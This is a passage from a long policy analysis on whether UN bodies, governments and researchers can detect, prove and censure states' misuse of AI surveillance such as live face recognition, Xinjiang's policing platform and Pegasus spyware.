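Now suppose that parliament amends the law. The new law lists the serious crimes that justify a search, and a judge must approve each operation for a set time and place. The police take the protesters off the watchlist, search for 40 named suspects at a time and delete other faces immediately. If each comparison between a face and a name is equally likely to go wrong, a list 500 times shorter cuts false alerts from 50 a day to about one every ten days. An independent laboratory tests the system for bias and finds no serious problem.

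| Standard | Whom it binds | Original system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant: a detailed law | States that have joined | Breaks it | Meets it |
| Covenant: necessity and proportionality | States that have joined | Breaks it for protesters, arguable for murder suspects | Arguably meets it |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | EU members | Breaks it | Arguably meets it |
| High Commissioner's 2021 moratorium | Nobody | Breaks it | Arguably meets it |
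| Working Group's 2025 red line | Nobody | Crosses it | Crosses it |

In any country that has joined the Covenant, critics could make a strong case against the original system without a rule about AI. Once the city has reformed, its system clearly breaches only the Working Group's red line, which is not binding. Critics therefore have a firm standard for condemning vague laws and the tracking of protesters, but a weak one for condemning live face recognition itself. The city could also resume its old practices by adding names to the list, which outsiders would struggle to notice.

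### What would settle the question

A ruling by the Human Rights Committee would help most. The best test would be a complaint from someone the cameras had scanned but the police had never stopped, in a country with a detailed law like the reformed one. If the Committee found a violation even there, critics could say the Covenant itself rules out live face recognition in public. If it found fault only with weak safeguards, the rule would concern only safeguards. At the Committee's usual pace, a complaint filed today would probably get an answer around the end of 2030.

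The Council could act sooner, when its resolution on digital technologies is due for renewal in 2027. The sponsors could add a sentence opposing the use of live face recognition to identify peaceful protesters. If another state called a vote on that sentence, China and India could no longer register vague reservations. But if the sentence were voted down, governments would cite the defeat as evidence that the practice is acceptable.

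Researchers could also study how accused governments defend themselves. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice reasoned that a state confirms a rule when it defends its conduct by appealing to an exception. Researchers could collect several years of government replies to letters about surveillance from UN special procedures, and sort them into denials, appeals to an exception, and claims that the matter is domestic. If most governments deny tracking protesters or insist that a judge approved it, they accept that a rule exists, and censure can hold them to it. If most reply that their surveillance is a domestic matter, campaigners would first have to persuade them that the rule exists.

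## Whether misuse of AI can be detected and proved

A rule against tracking protesters helps critics only if they can show that a government broke it. When a camera identifies a protester in the metro, the officers who stop the protester may say they are only checking tickets.

### Injuries and server logs

Torture also happens in secret, but it often leaves marks on the victim. Under the Istanbul Protocol, the UN's manual on investigating torture, doctors judge how closely each injury fits the person's account. When someone enters police custody healthy and comes out injured, the European Court of Human Rights expects the state to explain the injuries and normally holds it responsible if it can't.

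A protester who blames an arrest on face recognition has to show that the police own such a system and what it can do. The protester also has to show that officers used it to search for the protester's face and acted on the alert. A contract can prove the purchase, and a copy of the software can show what it does, but evidence of the search and the alert normally exists only in logs that the police control.

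Spyware use is easier to prove than camera surveillance because spyware can leave traces on the victim's phone, while a camera leaves none on the person it films. OHCHR (2022) describes how investigators exposed Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, by combining a leaked list of more than 50,000 phone numbers with forensic tests. A number's presence on the list did not prove that the phone had been attacked, so Amnesty's technicians examined 67 phones and found traces of Pegasus on 37.

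In Glukhin v. Russia, the European Court of Human Rights had to decide whether the police had used face recognition to find a man, although Russian law did not require them to record its use or show him any record. The court accepted that they had used it, because nobody offered another explanation for how they had found him so quickly and the government did not explicitly deny it. The Human Rights Committee could reason in the same way, but the inference is strongest after a quick arrest. If the police wait six months, or pass the name to an employer, the timing is no longer evidence that they used face recognition.

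### How investigators have exposed AI surveillance

The most complete evidence on an AI policing system comes from Xinjiang, the Chinese region where the authorities have interned Uyghurs and other Muslims on a vast scale. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which gathers data on residents and flags people for investigation. In 2018 Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the phone app officers use with it, and Cure53, a security company in Berlin, reverse engineered the app into readable code. The code contained the forms officers fill in and the behaviour they must investigate, including using too much electricity and avoiding the front door.

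The app's code could not show what happened to the people the platform flagged. In November 2019 a group of news organisations published leaked Chinese government documents that did, including a bulletin on one week in June 2017. The platform had flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the official name for the internment camps, and criminally detained another 706, so about two in three of those flagged lost their freedom. The Chinese embassy in London called the documents a fabrication, although experts had checked them before publication. Together, the app and the bulletin connect the software to detention about as firmly as outsiders can hope to, but outsiders needed luck to obtain each of them.

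Procurement records depend less on luck, because many governments advertise what they want to buy. In 2021 the Chinese province of Henan published a tender for a face recognition system to follow journalists and sort them into red, yellow and green categories. Reuters found the tender and the contract that followed, but could not establish whether the system was running. A tender is therefore much better evidence of what officials wanted than of what they did.

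Campaigners sometimes infer too much from procurement records. *Automating Repression Beyond Borders* (Harrison and Wisniak, 2026), a paper for ECNL, describes growing Turkish cooperation with China's pursuit of Uyghurs abroad. It cites as an example a contract worth 5.7 million lira (about $148,000) to supply face recognition and related equipment to the Istanbul police in May 2025. The contract proves that the police bought the equipment, but not whom they use it on.

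Technology firms can see some misuse that outsiders cannot. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned ChatGPT accounts whose users were debugging code and writing sales material for a tool that searched Western social media for protests. The material described Chinese security services as customers, a claim OpenAI could not verify. Apple warns people whose phones appear to have been attacked with spyware, but it does not tell them which government was responsible. Firms' disclosures cover only their own customers, and each firm decides what to publish.

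Insiders can link misuse to a particular victim. Former American intelligence operatives told Reuters about Project Raven, a hacking operation they had worked on for the United Arab Emirates. According to World Politics Review's *Can a U.N. Report Help Rein in Expansive and Abusive Digital Surveillance?*, the operation's stated purpose was to track Islamic State cells, but it also broke into the communications of activists and journalists. The operatives copied emails and personal photographs from the computer of Ahmed Mansoor, a well-known critic of the government. An Emirati court later sentenced him to ten years in prison.

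A state that builds its own tools, buys without public tenders and keeps its engineers loyal could evade most of these methods. Exposed cases therefore come disproportionately from governments that are careless, depend on foreign suppliers or face a press free enough to investigate them.

### Threats that arrive through proxies

AI-assisted harassment and transnational repression are harder to attribute to a government, because the people who make the threats seldom work for it openly. Meier and Nah analysed 160 interviews with human rights activists in Colombia, Egypt, Mexico and Kenya, and found that the state's relationship with non-state attackers ranged from close cooperation to complete independence. A critic who blames the state therefore has to show how closely it was working with the attacker.

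The legal standard is demanding. In Nicaragua v. United States, the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed and armed the Contra rebels. But it did not hold the United States responsible for the rebels' abuses, because the evidence did not show that the United States had controlled the operations in which they occurred. Critics don't need to meet a court's standard to accuse a government, but the government will point to any gap in their evidence.

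ICIJ's *New UN report highlights China’s alleged targeting of human rights activists* describes people suspected of acting for China who watched or harassed activists at the UN's own headquarters in Geneva. The cases that the UN Secretary-General compiled for the year to May 2025 include those of two Hong Kong democracy activists and a Uyghur linguist. The evidence does not prove that the suspects were acting for China.

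Investigators have often connected fake accounts through repeated phrases or mistakes typical of speakers of one language, but a language model can vary the phrases and correct the mistakes. But an operator who uses a commercial model leaves a record with the company. In February 2026 OpenAI described an account apparently linked to Chinese law enforcement, whose user had asked ChatGPT to edit reports on a campaign against critics abroad. According to those reports, operators had posed as American immigration officials to frighten a dissident in the United States and had spread false news of another dissident's death. OpenAI found online activity that matched some of the descriptions. A more careful operator could avoid leaving a record with any company by running an open model on a private computer.

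Often nobody can tell whether a threat involved AI. Harrison and Wisniak blame this partly on technology companies that disclose little, and they use hypothetical cases to fill the gaps in their paper. Their work is therefore useful for understanding what governments could do, but it gives little evidence of how often they do it. This may not matter much for censure. A threat to a refugee's mother is wrong whoever or whatever wrote it, and critics can accuse a government of making the threat without proving that it used a language model.

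Courts in the countries where exiles live can compel evidence and weigh it in public. Privacy International treats lawsuits by Gulf exiles in Britain as an "avenue of resistance". In January 2026 the High Court in London ordered Saudi Arabia to pay more than £3 million to the satirist Ghanem al-Masarir, after finding it responsible for infecting his phones with Pegasus spyware. But his case relied on forensic evidence from the phones, which victims of anonymous abuse on social media don't have. The *Submission to the OHCHR* (2026) by the Citizen Lab, a Toronto research group that investigates spyware, asks the UN human rights office to identify and document such cases itself.

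### What accusations over cyberattacks achieved

Governments have faced a similar problem with cyberattacks. Many experts once thought it insoluble because attackers can route their traffic through other people's computers. In 2014 the United States publicly blamed another state for a cyberattack for the first time, when it charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. Rupp and Paulus (2023), in *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, collected 164 such accusations by four countries, 109 of them American. The governments mentioned evidence in only some of these accusations and stated their level of confidence in only a few.

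The main study of what these accusations achieve is by the political scientist Martha Finnemore and the lawyer Duncan Hollis. According to Berkil's *Accusations and International Law in Global Cybersecurity*, they divide an accusation into attribution, exposure and condemnation. Attribution identifies who did it, exposure makes it public, and condemnation calls it wrong. In *Beyond Naming and Shaming* (2020), Finnemore and Hollis conclude that accused states always deny the charge or decline to comment, "without changing behaviour".

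The legal scholar Kristen Eichensehr, writing in Jotwell, an online journal of legal criticism, reviews an article which argues that accusations about conduct online have less to enforce because the rules are less settled than the ban on torture. UN members agreed on 11 norms for cyberspace in 2015, but these are voluntary and abstract, like the General Assembly's resolution on AI.

Finnemore and Hollis think an accusation can still be useful as an "opening bid" for a new norm. The accuser implies that everyone should stop doing what the accused did, and other governments accept, limit or reject the idea. If enough of them repeat the accusation over the years, it may become evidence of international law. *Cyber Diplomacy through Official Public Attribution* makes a similar argument based on accusations from 2000 to 2023, including those that followed Iran's attack on Albania in 2022. Both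 works describe how a norm could grow, but they don't show that states have begun to obey one. On this view, critics would have a reason to condemn live face recognition even in a country that has broken no binding rule.

There is little evidence that accusations have reduced cyberattacks. *Cyber legalism* (Kello, 2021) describes adversaries who keep attacking despite repeated warnings from Western leaders. The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (2025), a research consortium that counts attacks, announced a study titled "Why deterrence does not work (yet)" and noted that incidents keep rising. The rising count is weak evidence that accusations fail, though, because investigators have become better at finding attacks and nobody knows how many there would have been without the accusations.

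The most encouraging case is China after the 2014 charges. The security company FireEye saw intrusions by Chinese groups fall from the middle of that year, before China and the United States agreed in September 2015 not to steal each other's trade secrets. FireEye listed military reform and American pressure as possible reasons alongside public exposure, so it is unclear how much the accusations contributed. *Facing the Faceless Adversaries*, a doctoral dissertation at UCLA, uses case studies from four countries to argue that criminal charges deter hackers who want status but tend not to deter those who want money. It concedes that nobody has rigorously proved that the charges had any effect. On this theory, a government that watches protesters to stay in power would be among the harder ones to deter, because its goal is practical.

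After a cyberattack, the victim usually knows that something happened and has to work out who did it. With domestic surveillance, it is usually harder to find out what was done. The police own the cameras in a city's metro, for example, but nobody outside knows what they did with them. *The Attribution Dividend*, a paper from the German foreign policy institute SWP, suggests that governments may publicly blame others for sabotage more often than for other cyber operations because its effects are visible. Surveillance of a country's own citizens has hardly any visible effects. Its victims also have no intelligence service to investigate for them, as an attacked state does. Foreign governments may know what happened, but publishing it risks revealing their sources.

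Exposure may not be enough even when the facts are clear. Egloff notes in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that information has political effects only when people collectively recognise it and make an issue of it, and that states often deny responsibility even when nobody believes them.

Some companies and think tanks want an international body to decide who was behind cyberattacks. Eichensehr (2020) thinks such a body should add to the accusations that governments and private groups make, not replace them. In Jotwell she proposes requiring governments to publish enough evidence for others to check their accusations. China and Russia now also make cyber accusations against the United States, and without evidence the public can only choose which government to believe. The evidence rule would suit accusations about AI surveillance too.

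### Whether surveillance silences the people who would report it

Almost every method of exposure described above depends on someone talking, and censure depends on local groups passing on what they hear. In June 2026 Gina Romero, the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of assembly and association, presented a report to the Human Rights Council arguing that surveillance stops both. The report is based on *Pushed into the Shadows*, a study by Romero, Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of chilling effects, the changes people make to their behaviour because they fear what watchers might learn.

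Computer Weekly's *Chilling effects of surveillance threaten democracy, UN finds* (2026) reports that researchers took testimony from 152 activists, human rights defenders and journalists across 84 states, who had all been targeted by some form of digital surveillance. Romero's *Constant Digital Monitoring Is Quieting Public Voices Worldwide* (2026) reports that whistleblowers and other sources have become reluctant to speak to campaigners and the media. Groups avoid one another, and even their donors, for fear of guilt by association. Her *The Quiet Erosion of Collective Action Under Digital Surveillance* (2026) adds that some groups have deleted their websites and archives to protect staff. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *UN Special Rapporteur Report* describes activists who drop critical words from reports to donors and present human rights work as neutral aid.

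If activists commonly delete their archives or recast their groups as aid charities, this directly weakens censure. The archives may hold the only record of earlier arrests, and a group that now calls itself an aid charity will not send the UN a complaint about the police. The annual reports that researchers use to score abuse would also contain less information, so a country whose activists had gone quiet might appear to have improved.

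The study's method is much better suited to showing how surveillance changes people's work than how often it does. It has fewer than two witnesses per state and no comparison group of activists who had not been targeted. It could understate the harm, because people who gave up altogether may never have been available to interview, or overstate it, because people with the worst experiences may have been keenest to speak. Many of the witnesses also faced arrest or break-ins, so their testimony can't isolate the effect of the digital surveillance. *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights* (Murray, Fussey and colleagues, 2023) had earlier examined such effects in Uganda and Zimbabwe, but it was also qualitative and shares two of the study's three authors, so it is only partly independent support.

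Festic, Buchi and colleagues ran an experiment that followed a representative sample of people over time and found that awareness of data surveillance made them censor themselves. This is causal evidence, which testimony can't provide. The effect was subtle, and the participants were ordinary internet users in a democratic society, with far less to fear than a dissident. The finding makes Romero's account more believable but doesn't show how large the effect is on activists in a police state.

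*On the Virtues of Information Security in the UK Climate Movement* (2025) finds that British policing has chilled both moderate and radical climate activists but has not suppressed them. It calls the state a powerful adversary that limits itself, since protest and encryption remain legal and the police must meet certain thresholds before watching a group digitally. Local groups are more likely to fall silent in countries without such limits, which are also the countries where outsiders have the fewest other sources of information.

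Romero responds to the difficulty of proof by calling for a precautionary approach, in which governments and companies assess the combined effect of all their surveillance without first having to trace each harm to a particular tool. This makes sense for a city deciding whether to buy cameras, but it is a weaker basis for censure because a government can dismiss a cumulative risk more easily than harm to a named victim.

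### Whether scrutiny pushes governments into digital repression

No published study appears to test whether governments move from physical to digital repression after outsiders criticise them. The nearest research examines whether digital repression replaces violence at all. In *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (2020), Erica Frantz, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Joseph Wright found that dictatorships that increased digital repression also increased torture and killings of opponents. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), Xu Xu found that digital surveillance in China was associated with more arrests of political activists. Xu attributes this to the authorities having better information about whom to arrest.

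Both results suggest that cameras help governments use force, but neither rules out that governments replace force with cameras when critics are watching. A frightened government may increase every kind of repression at once, so its use of cameras and force would rise together whatever critics did. Testing this also requires comparing governments that critics condemned for violence with similar ones that they left alone.

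### What the indices count

To run that comparison, researchers need a yearly measure of AI surveillance. The best-known count is in Feldstein (2019), *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. One full-time researcher and some volunteers searched news reports, company documents and other public sources on 176 countries. They found that at least 75 were using AI for surveillance, including 64 with face recognition and 52 with "smart policing", which covers software that analyses crime data.

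Feldstein's AI Global Surveillance Index records only whether a country has AI surveillance technology. It doesn't distinguish one trial camera from cameras on every street, or lawful uses from unlawful ones. Feldstein chose not to score countries by degree because so little is known that doing so would have introduced the researchers' own bias. Most of the sources date from 2017 to 2019, and Feldstein warns that it is nearly impossible to establish which systems were in use in a given year. Without dates, nobody can tell whether a government bought a system before or after being criticized.

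Feldstein's index also depends on how much people can find out in each country. It recorded AI surveillance in 51 percent of advanced democracies and 37 percent of closed autocracies. It would show the same gap if the true figure were 60 percent in both groups, but public sources revealed 85 percent of the cases in democracies and 62 percent of those in closed autocracies. Feldstein left out Angola, Belarus, Hungary and several other countries that showed signs of AI surveillance because the researchers could verify too little, so critics who chose targets from the index would have passed over Belarus.

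Feldstein's 2022 update, which also covers big data tools, raised the count to 97 of 179 countries. Some of that rise must reflect wider definitions and better searching rather than growth. In a separate 2023 inventory, Feldstein and Brian Kot found that at least 74 governments had bought commercial spyware or phone extraction tools since 2011. Like the index, the inventory records purchases, not victims.

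Expert surveys come closer to recording abuse. The Digital Society Project, part of the Varieties of Democracy research programme, asks specialists on each country how extensively the government monitors political content on social media, shuts down the internet and arrests people for what they post. It publishes new scores every year, with estimates going back to 2000. Freedom House's annual *Freedom on the Net* also scores online surveillance, but for only about 70 countries. Both were designed around the internet, so a government could cover its capital in face recognition cameras without much change in either score. Experts also learn about secret surveillance from the same leaks and campaigners as everyone else, so an exposure could lower a country's score even if its conduct had not changed.

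### The data that would settle the question

The most useful data would come from the police. London's Metropolitan Police publishes the size of the watch list and the number of faces scanned, alerts and arrests for each use of live face recognition. If other forces had to publish the same figures, along with the reasons people were on the list, anyone could see whether protesters were being added. Independent inspectors would also need access to the original logs, since a force could hide a search by leaving it out of the published totals.

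Few repressive governments will agree to that, so researchers should find out how wrong the present measures are. They could start at little expense by checking Feldstein's list of doubtful countries against later contracts, court cases and leaks to see how many of those governments had the technology in 2019. They could also compare the Digital Society Project's scores for Xinjiang's worst years with the leaked figures on detentions, although the scores cover China as a whole. If experts had missed a system that flagged more than 24,000 people in a week, their scores for less studied countries would deserve little trust.

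Researchers could use existing data to test whether international scrutiny pushes governments towards digital repression. The Digital Society Project's scores cover the same years as the UN's Universal Periodic Review (UPR), which reviews countries in an order set by lottery. If social media monitoring rose in review years while physical abuse stayed level, the reviews would probably be pushing governments towards digital methods. If neither changed, the data would give no sign that reviews have this effect. Testing the effect of outright condemnation would require the dates on which governments began using their systems, which now come mostly from tenders, leaks and occasional lawsuits.

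## Which states and bodies would do the censuring

Evidence that a government has misused AI matters only if somebody uses it to accuse that government by name. Campaigners do this freely, but Murdie and Davis found that they achieve little without allies. The most prominent outside allies are international organisations, which name culprits less often than they used to.

### Condemnation without a culprit

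Squatrito, Lundgren and Sommerer (2019), in *Shaming by international organizations*, searched about 20,000 resolutions and other decisions from 27 international organisations, dated 1980 to 2015, for words such as "condemns" and "deplores". The UN General Assembly issued more than half of the roughly 3,000 condemnations they found. It did not name the culprit in 12 percent of its condemnations in the 1980s, and in 62 percent by the end of the period.

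Most of this change came from the Assembly naming culprits less often. For every 100 resolutions in the 1980s, it issued about 100 condemnations, and about 88 of them named a culprit. After the Cold War it issued about 25 per 100 resolutions, and about ten named one. Condemnations without a culprit rose only slightly, from 12 to 15 or 16 per 100 resolutions. Part of the fall in naming is explained by the end of apartheid in South Africa, which had been one of the two most frequent targets. About half of the culprits the Assembly still names are rebel or terrorist groups.

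In *Shaming without naming* (2019), a shorter account for general readers, Squatrito and colleagues suggest that leaving out the target's name may be a compromise between governments that want to avoid a quarrel. It may also let them support a principle when they cannot accuse anyone for political reasons.

UN texts on AI follow this pattern. The General Assembly's 2024 resolution, which Mishra reports it adopted without a vote, names no offenders. In its 2023 resolution on privacy, the UN Human Rights Council noted "with concern" that face recognition and some predictive algorithms are likely to result in discrimination, but named no government that uses them in that way. A draft before the UN Human Rights Council (2026) describes synthetic media as "increasingly being used" to deter women and girls from public life, without mentioning who uses them. States can hardly accuse a fellow member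 in a text that every member must accept. Morocco World News lists Morocco among the sponsors of the Council's 2023 resolution on digital technologies. Journalists investigating Pegasus had identified Morocco as a user of the spyware, though Morocco denies using it.

Governments are occasionally named, as in November's vote on digital surveillance in North Korea and Türk's remarks about Angola, Myanmar and Serbia. But North Korea has few allies, and Türk did not need to win a vote to speak. Condemning a practice without naming who is responsible may still help to build a rule, but it does not embarrass any particular government.

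### The vote on Xinjiang

On 31 August 2022 the UN human rights office published an assessment of Xinjiang, where police software had flagged thousands of people for detention. It concluded that China's treatment of Uyghurs and other Muslims there might amount to crimes against humanity. The United States, Britain and several other governments then asked the Human Rights Council to debate the assessment, but did not ask it to condemn China or send investigators.

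On 6 October the Council rejected the motion by 19 votes to 17, with 11 abstentions. The motion would have passed if two opponents had changed sides or three abstaining states had supported it. It was only the second motion the Council had rejected since it began work in 2006.

China's ambassador, Chen Xu, warned that other developing countries would be the next targets. Indonesia's ambassador said that the world's largest Muslim country could not ignore the plight of fellow Muslims, but that a debate without China's consent would not bring meaningful progress. India abstained, citing its long-standing practice on votes about single countries. Indonesia and India objected to the procedure, so better evidence about the camps or the software would probably not have changed their votes.

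The Organisation of Islamic Cooperation (OIC), which represents 57 mostly Muslim states, accounts for 31 percent of the condemnations that Squatrito and colleagues counted. It aims nearly all of them at non-members, above all Israel. Protecting Muslim minorities is one of its most prominent goals, but in 2019 its foreign ministers praised China for the care it gave its Muslim citizens. Twelve OIC members voted against the 2022 debate, and only one, Somalia, voted for it.

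Seven weeks later the same Council voted 25 to 6, with 16 abstentions, to send a fact-finding mission on Iran's crackdown on protests, a much stronger step than a debate. The violence in Iran was recent and visible, which may have helped, but Iran also had much less to offer or withhold than China.

### China's review in 2024

The Universal Periodic Review needs no vote, so a majority can't block criticism there, but it can surround the criticism with praise. At China's review in January 2024, each government had 45 seconds to speak. *China's UPR Report Card* (Irwin, 2024), a column for the Uyghur Human Rights Project, quotes a Chinese diplomatic note asking other governments for "constructive recommendations" in view of their friendly relations with China.

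According to the Jamestown Foundation's *China's UPR* (2024), 83 governments made recommendations beginning with the word "continue", compared with 16 in 2009, 64 in 2013 and 81 in 2018. Such recommendations usually imply that China is already on the right track. Of the 36 governments that submitted written questions beforehand, 16 used them to praise China.

A government's use of "continue" is only a rough sign of approval. Argentina, for instance, asked China to continue cooperating with the UN human rights office but also to allow more visits. The Jamestown Foundation reads the small rise since 2018 as a sign that Chinese influence may have peaked. It may be right, but the rise could also be small because about half of the governments that spoke were already using the word, which left China fewer to win over.

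The critics were better coordinated than before. Eighteen governments raised Hong Kong, up from six in 2018, and eleven cited the UN's Xinjiang assessment. At least 26, most of them European, made a recommendation that Irwin rates as strong. Even they said little about surveillance, and Irwin lists only four recommendations under privacy. Czechia told China to end privacy violations through online censorship and surveillance. Montenegro asked it to ensure that mass surveillance respects fundamental rights, and Tunisia asked it to "pursue efforts" to protect personal information.

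Costa Rica's request was the only one of the four to mention an AI technology. Costa Rica asked China to establish norms, based on international human rights standards, for using biometric data in face recognition and "cyber policing" systems. This is more specific about the technology than Czechia's demand, but it would have China write rules rather than stop any practice. China could point to its 2021 law on personal information and the face recognition rules its regulators issued in March 2025. Those rules bind companies in some detail but keep the law's exception for public security.

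In its formal response, China accepted 290 of the 428 recommendations and rejected 98 as politically motivated, including calls to carry out the recommendations in the Xinjiang assessment. A government can easily accept a demand for norms and claim to have met it, or reject a demand to stop as hostile. Critics who want a usable commitment could ask for something in between, such as publishing how many people the police search for using facial recognition each year.

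China's efforts to prevent criticism before the review are better evidence that it cares about censure than its answer afterwards. Its diplomats have made such efforts for decades. The Jamestown Foundation recounts that in 1990 ten Chinese officials visited an African diplomat's hotel room in Geneva to explain how to vote and what the consequences of refusing would be for the diplomat's country. This pressure also keeps many of the governments whose criticism might surprise Beijing from voicing it.

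### Governments that stay away

China attends its Universal Periodic Review at the UN Human Rights Council and manages the result, but the United States has now refused twice to attend. In 2025 a State Department official said that taking part "implies endorsement" of the Council's work and ignores its failure to condemn the worst violators, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *United States Opts Out of Universal Periodic Review* (2025). ABC News' *The US to become first nation to fully shun* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying this November that the department gives the Council "no credibility".

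The Xinjiang vote gives some support to the complaint about selective condemnation. The American withdrawal makes the problem worse, because the United States was one of the 17 states that voted to debate Xinjiang, and at China's 2024 review it demanded an end to the surveillance of critics abroad. An administration that no longer engages with the Council can't press such demands there, and it has little reason to fear the Council's opinion of its own surveillance.

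On 10 November the Council postponed the American review without a vote (Naharnet, *UN body agrees to postpone review of US rights record*, 2026). Before the session, ISHR's *Human Rights Council must urgently address persistent non-cooperation with the UPR* (2026) carried a joint appeal from campaigning organisations for urgent action. Afterwards, in *US skipping mandatory review requires immediate response from UN Human Rights Council* (2026), ISHR urged member states to place the country under tighter scrutiny. The American Civil Liberties Union and its allies have asked Türk to present an update on rights in the United States early next year. The update would at least put criticism on record without American consent.

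Postponing a review has worked before. Israel did not attend its review in January 2013 but appeared nine months later, after long diplomatic efforts. However, its ambassador had written that the country intended to return. Lane and Storey observe in *Achieving Universality* that the Council treats an absent government as if it were merely late and has no other procedure for one that has announced it will not come. They see a risk that other dissatisfied governments will follow if withdrawal has no consequences.

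Nicaragua left the UN Human Rights Council partway through its Universal Periodic Review. In November 2024 it submitted a report, sent a recorded video and received 279 recommendations from 88 states. It announced its withdrawal the following February, after UN experts had presented a report on its abuses. It never said which recommendations it accepted, and the Council has postponed adopting the outcome three times, most recently in October 2026. The recommendations still exist, but campaigners cannot cite any government promise to carry them out.

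The Council has not completed a review of Myanmar since the 2021 coup, because the General Assembly has never decided whether the army or the rival National Unity Government represents the country. Türk has criticised surveillance there, but no delegation can answer for it at a review. The UN human rights office still advertises "100% participation" in the current round, a claim that Lane and Storey rightly say needs qualifying.

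### What the UN can still do

The UN Human Rights Council still names governments. *UN Human Rights Council once again navigates troubled waters* (Velez, 2026) counts 37 resolutions at the session that ended on 7 October. Nine dealt with serious violations in particular countries, among them Russia, Sudan, Venezuela and Georgia. Four African states, including South Africa, supported the one on Sudan, so governments do sometimes criticise others in their own region.

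Surveillance does not yet get a country onto this list. At the same session, Bangladesh and other Global South governments led the Council's first resolution devoted to AI and human rights. Velez highlights the resolution's concern that a few actors will control the technology. Governments worried about being left behind have less reason to criticise one another's surveillance, though many of their citizens may have plenty of reason to object.

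Funding is a more immediate constraint. ISHR reports that efficiency measures have already cut resources and reporting for special procedures, and currently affect about one in four of the experts' thematic mandates. Experts with fewer staff can write fewer letters and check fewer technical claims. The cuts result from the UN's financial crisis, and the United States owed most of the unpaid dues at the start of 2026. The UN is also planning a major restructuring and choosing a new Secretary-General.

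Some of the Council's work produces no public criticism. This year it closed a case against Tajikistan under its confidential complaint procedure, the first it had considered in plenary since 2014, and disclosed no outcome. A complaint about surveillance could end the same way.

### Critics with cameras of their own

At China's review, Britain called for Uyghurs and Tibetans to live without fear of surveillance, while London's police scan crowds with live face recognition. The two practices are very different in purpose and scale, and Britain can point to its published figures and to courts that hear challenges. It can still condemn China for tracking an ethnic group, but it can't condemn live face recognition as such without condemning its own police. A government that uses a tool therefore tends to be a weak advocate for the broad bans that campaigners want.

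Governments that export the tools also have commercial reasons to stay silent. In Feldstein's 2019 count, Chinese companies had supplied AI surveillance technology to 63 countries and American companies to 32. Israel's defence ministry licenses sales of spyware such as Pegasus, so criticising a foreign customer would mean criticising its own decision to approve the sale.

Accused governments use their critics' own misdeeds to deflect criticism. *The Diplomacy of Whataboutism and US Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2024), by Wilfred Chow and Dov Levin, reports survey experiments on this tactic in the United States. Americans became less supportive of their government's criticism of another country when that country pointed to American misdeeds, especially recent and similar ones. The State Department's monitoring of visa applicants is recent, and it is similar to surveillance the United States might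 criticize abroad. The experiments measured opinion in the country making the criticism, so they don't show that hypocrisy makes the accused government less likely to change. But leaders who lose support at home have less reason to keep up a campaign.

Hypocrisy may matter more to whether governments criticize others than to whether other governments accept their criticism. In Terman and Voeten's data, governments were somewhat more likely to accept demands from states that sold them arms. If surveillance works the same way, complaints from a state that supplies the technology would carry extra weight because that state could cut off updates and spare parts. The most influential critics would then be among the least willing to speak up.

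### Small states, regional bodies and independent experts

Costa Rica has no army, sells little or no spyware, and in 2022 became the first country to call for a moratorium on the spyware trade, so China would struggle to portray it as a rival defending its own companies. Costa Rica also has a free trade agreement with China, so it took a risk by raising face recognition at all. But in Gruffydd-Jones's experiment, the African Union's criticism of China had no effect in either direction, so a neutral critic's only advantage may be that it does no harm.

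Small states are also easier to punish. After the Norwegian Nobel Committee gave the Peace Prize to the Chinese dissident Liu Xiaobo in 2010, China froze political relations with Norway for six years, although Norway's government does not choose the winner. In 2019 The Gambia, with the OIC's support, took Myanmar to the International Court of Justice over its treatment of the Rohingya, but in 2022 it abstained on whether to debate Xinjiang. A small country's willingness to accuse another depends partly on the size of the accused and on whether other states will support it.

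Regional bodies could do some of the censuring. Their political assemblies have rarely condemned anyone. Global organisations with broad mandates issued 88 percent of the condemnations that Squatrito and colleagues found, and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, whose members include China and Russia, issued none. But the count leaves out courts and expert commissions, which do much of the criticising at regional level. In 2023 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled that Colombia had violated the rights of a lawyers' collective by spying on its members. The same year the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, which brings together national legislators, named Azerbaijan, Greece, Hungary, Poland and Spain in a resolution on Pegasus and similar spyware. These bodies were criticising their own members, which makes it hard for the targets to dismiss the criticism as foreign hostility.

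AI was not the central issue in either case, and regional coverage is uneven. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights passed a resolution on mass surveillance in 2023 but did not name any state. Asia has no regional human rights court, so China's neighbours have no equivalent body to turn to.

Independent experts may be the best placed to name a government for using AI, because they don't need other states to agree on each sentence. In March 2025 the UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran reported that the authorities were using drones and face recognition to enforce the compulsory headscarf. The UN human rights office published its Xinjiang assessment despite Chinese lobbying to stop it. China still dismissed that report as disinformation by hostile forces, but a government can't answer independent experts by saying that they use the same cameras. The experts'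 weakness is that they can depend on states for their authority. The Iran mission exists only because 25 states voted for it.

### What would settle the question

Researchers could use recommendations from the UN's Universal Periodic Review to test whether a critic's own record matters. They would collect every recommendation about surveillance, face recognition or spyware and note whether the government making it used or exported such tools at the time. They would then compare how often target states accepted recommendations from each group of critics, matching the recommendations by how much they asked for. To detect a rise in acceptance from the usual 56 percent to 66 percent for critics with clean records, researchers would need about 370 recommendations from each group. Surveillance comes up so seldom that they would probably have to combine all four rounds of the review.

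The same data would show which governments are willing to speak out. If exporters of surveillance technology raise the subject as often as other governments with similar political ties to the target, commercial interest isn't stopping them from speaking out.

ISHR notes that the Council must decide when the fifth round of reviews will start no later than its next regular session, in early 2027, and consultations on preparing that round are under way. If members agree on consequences for governments that refuse to attend, states that would prefer to avoid public review will again face it. If they only set another date, a government criticised for its use of AI will know that it can stay away with few consequences.

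## What governments did after being named for AI surveillance

No dataset yet tracks what governments do with an AI system after outsiders condemn it, so the closest evidence comes from individual cases. The best documented are police software in Xinjiang, face recognition in Moscow, headscarf surveillance in Iran, face recognition at Hungary's Pride marches, a Dutch welfare-fraud system and a camera network in Belgrade. Any of these governments may have changed course, or refused to, for reasons unrelated to the criticism.

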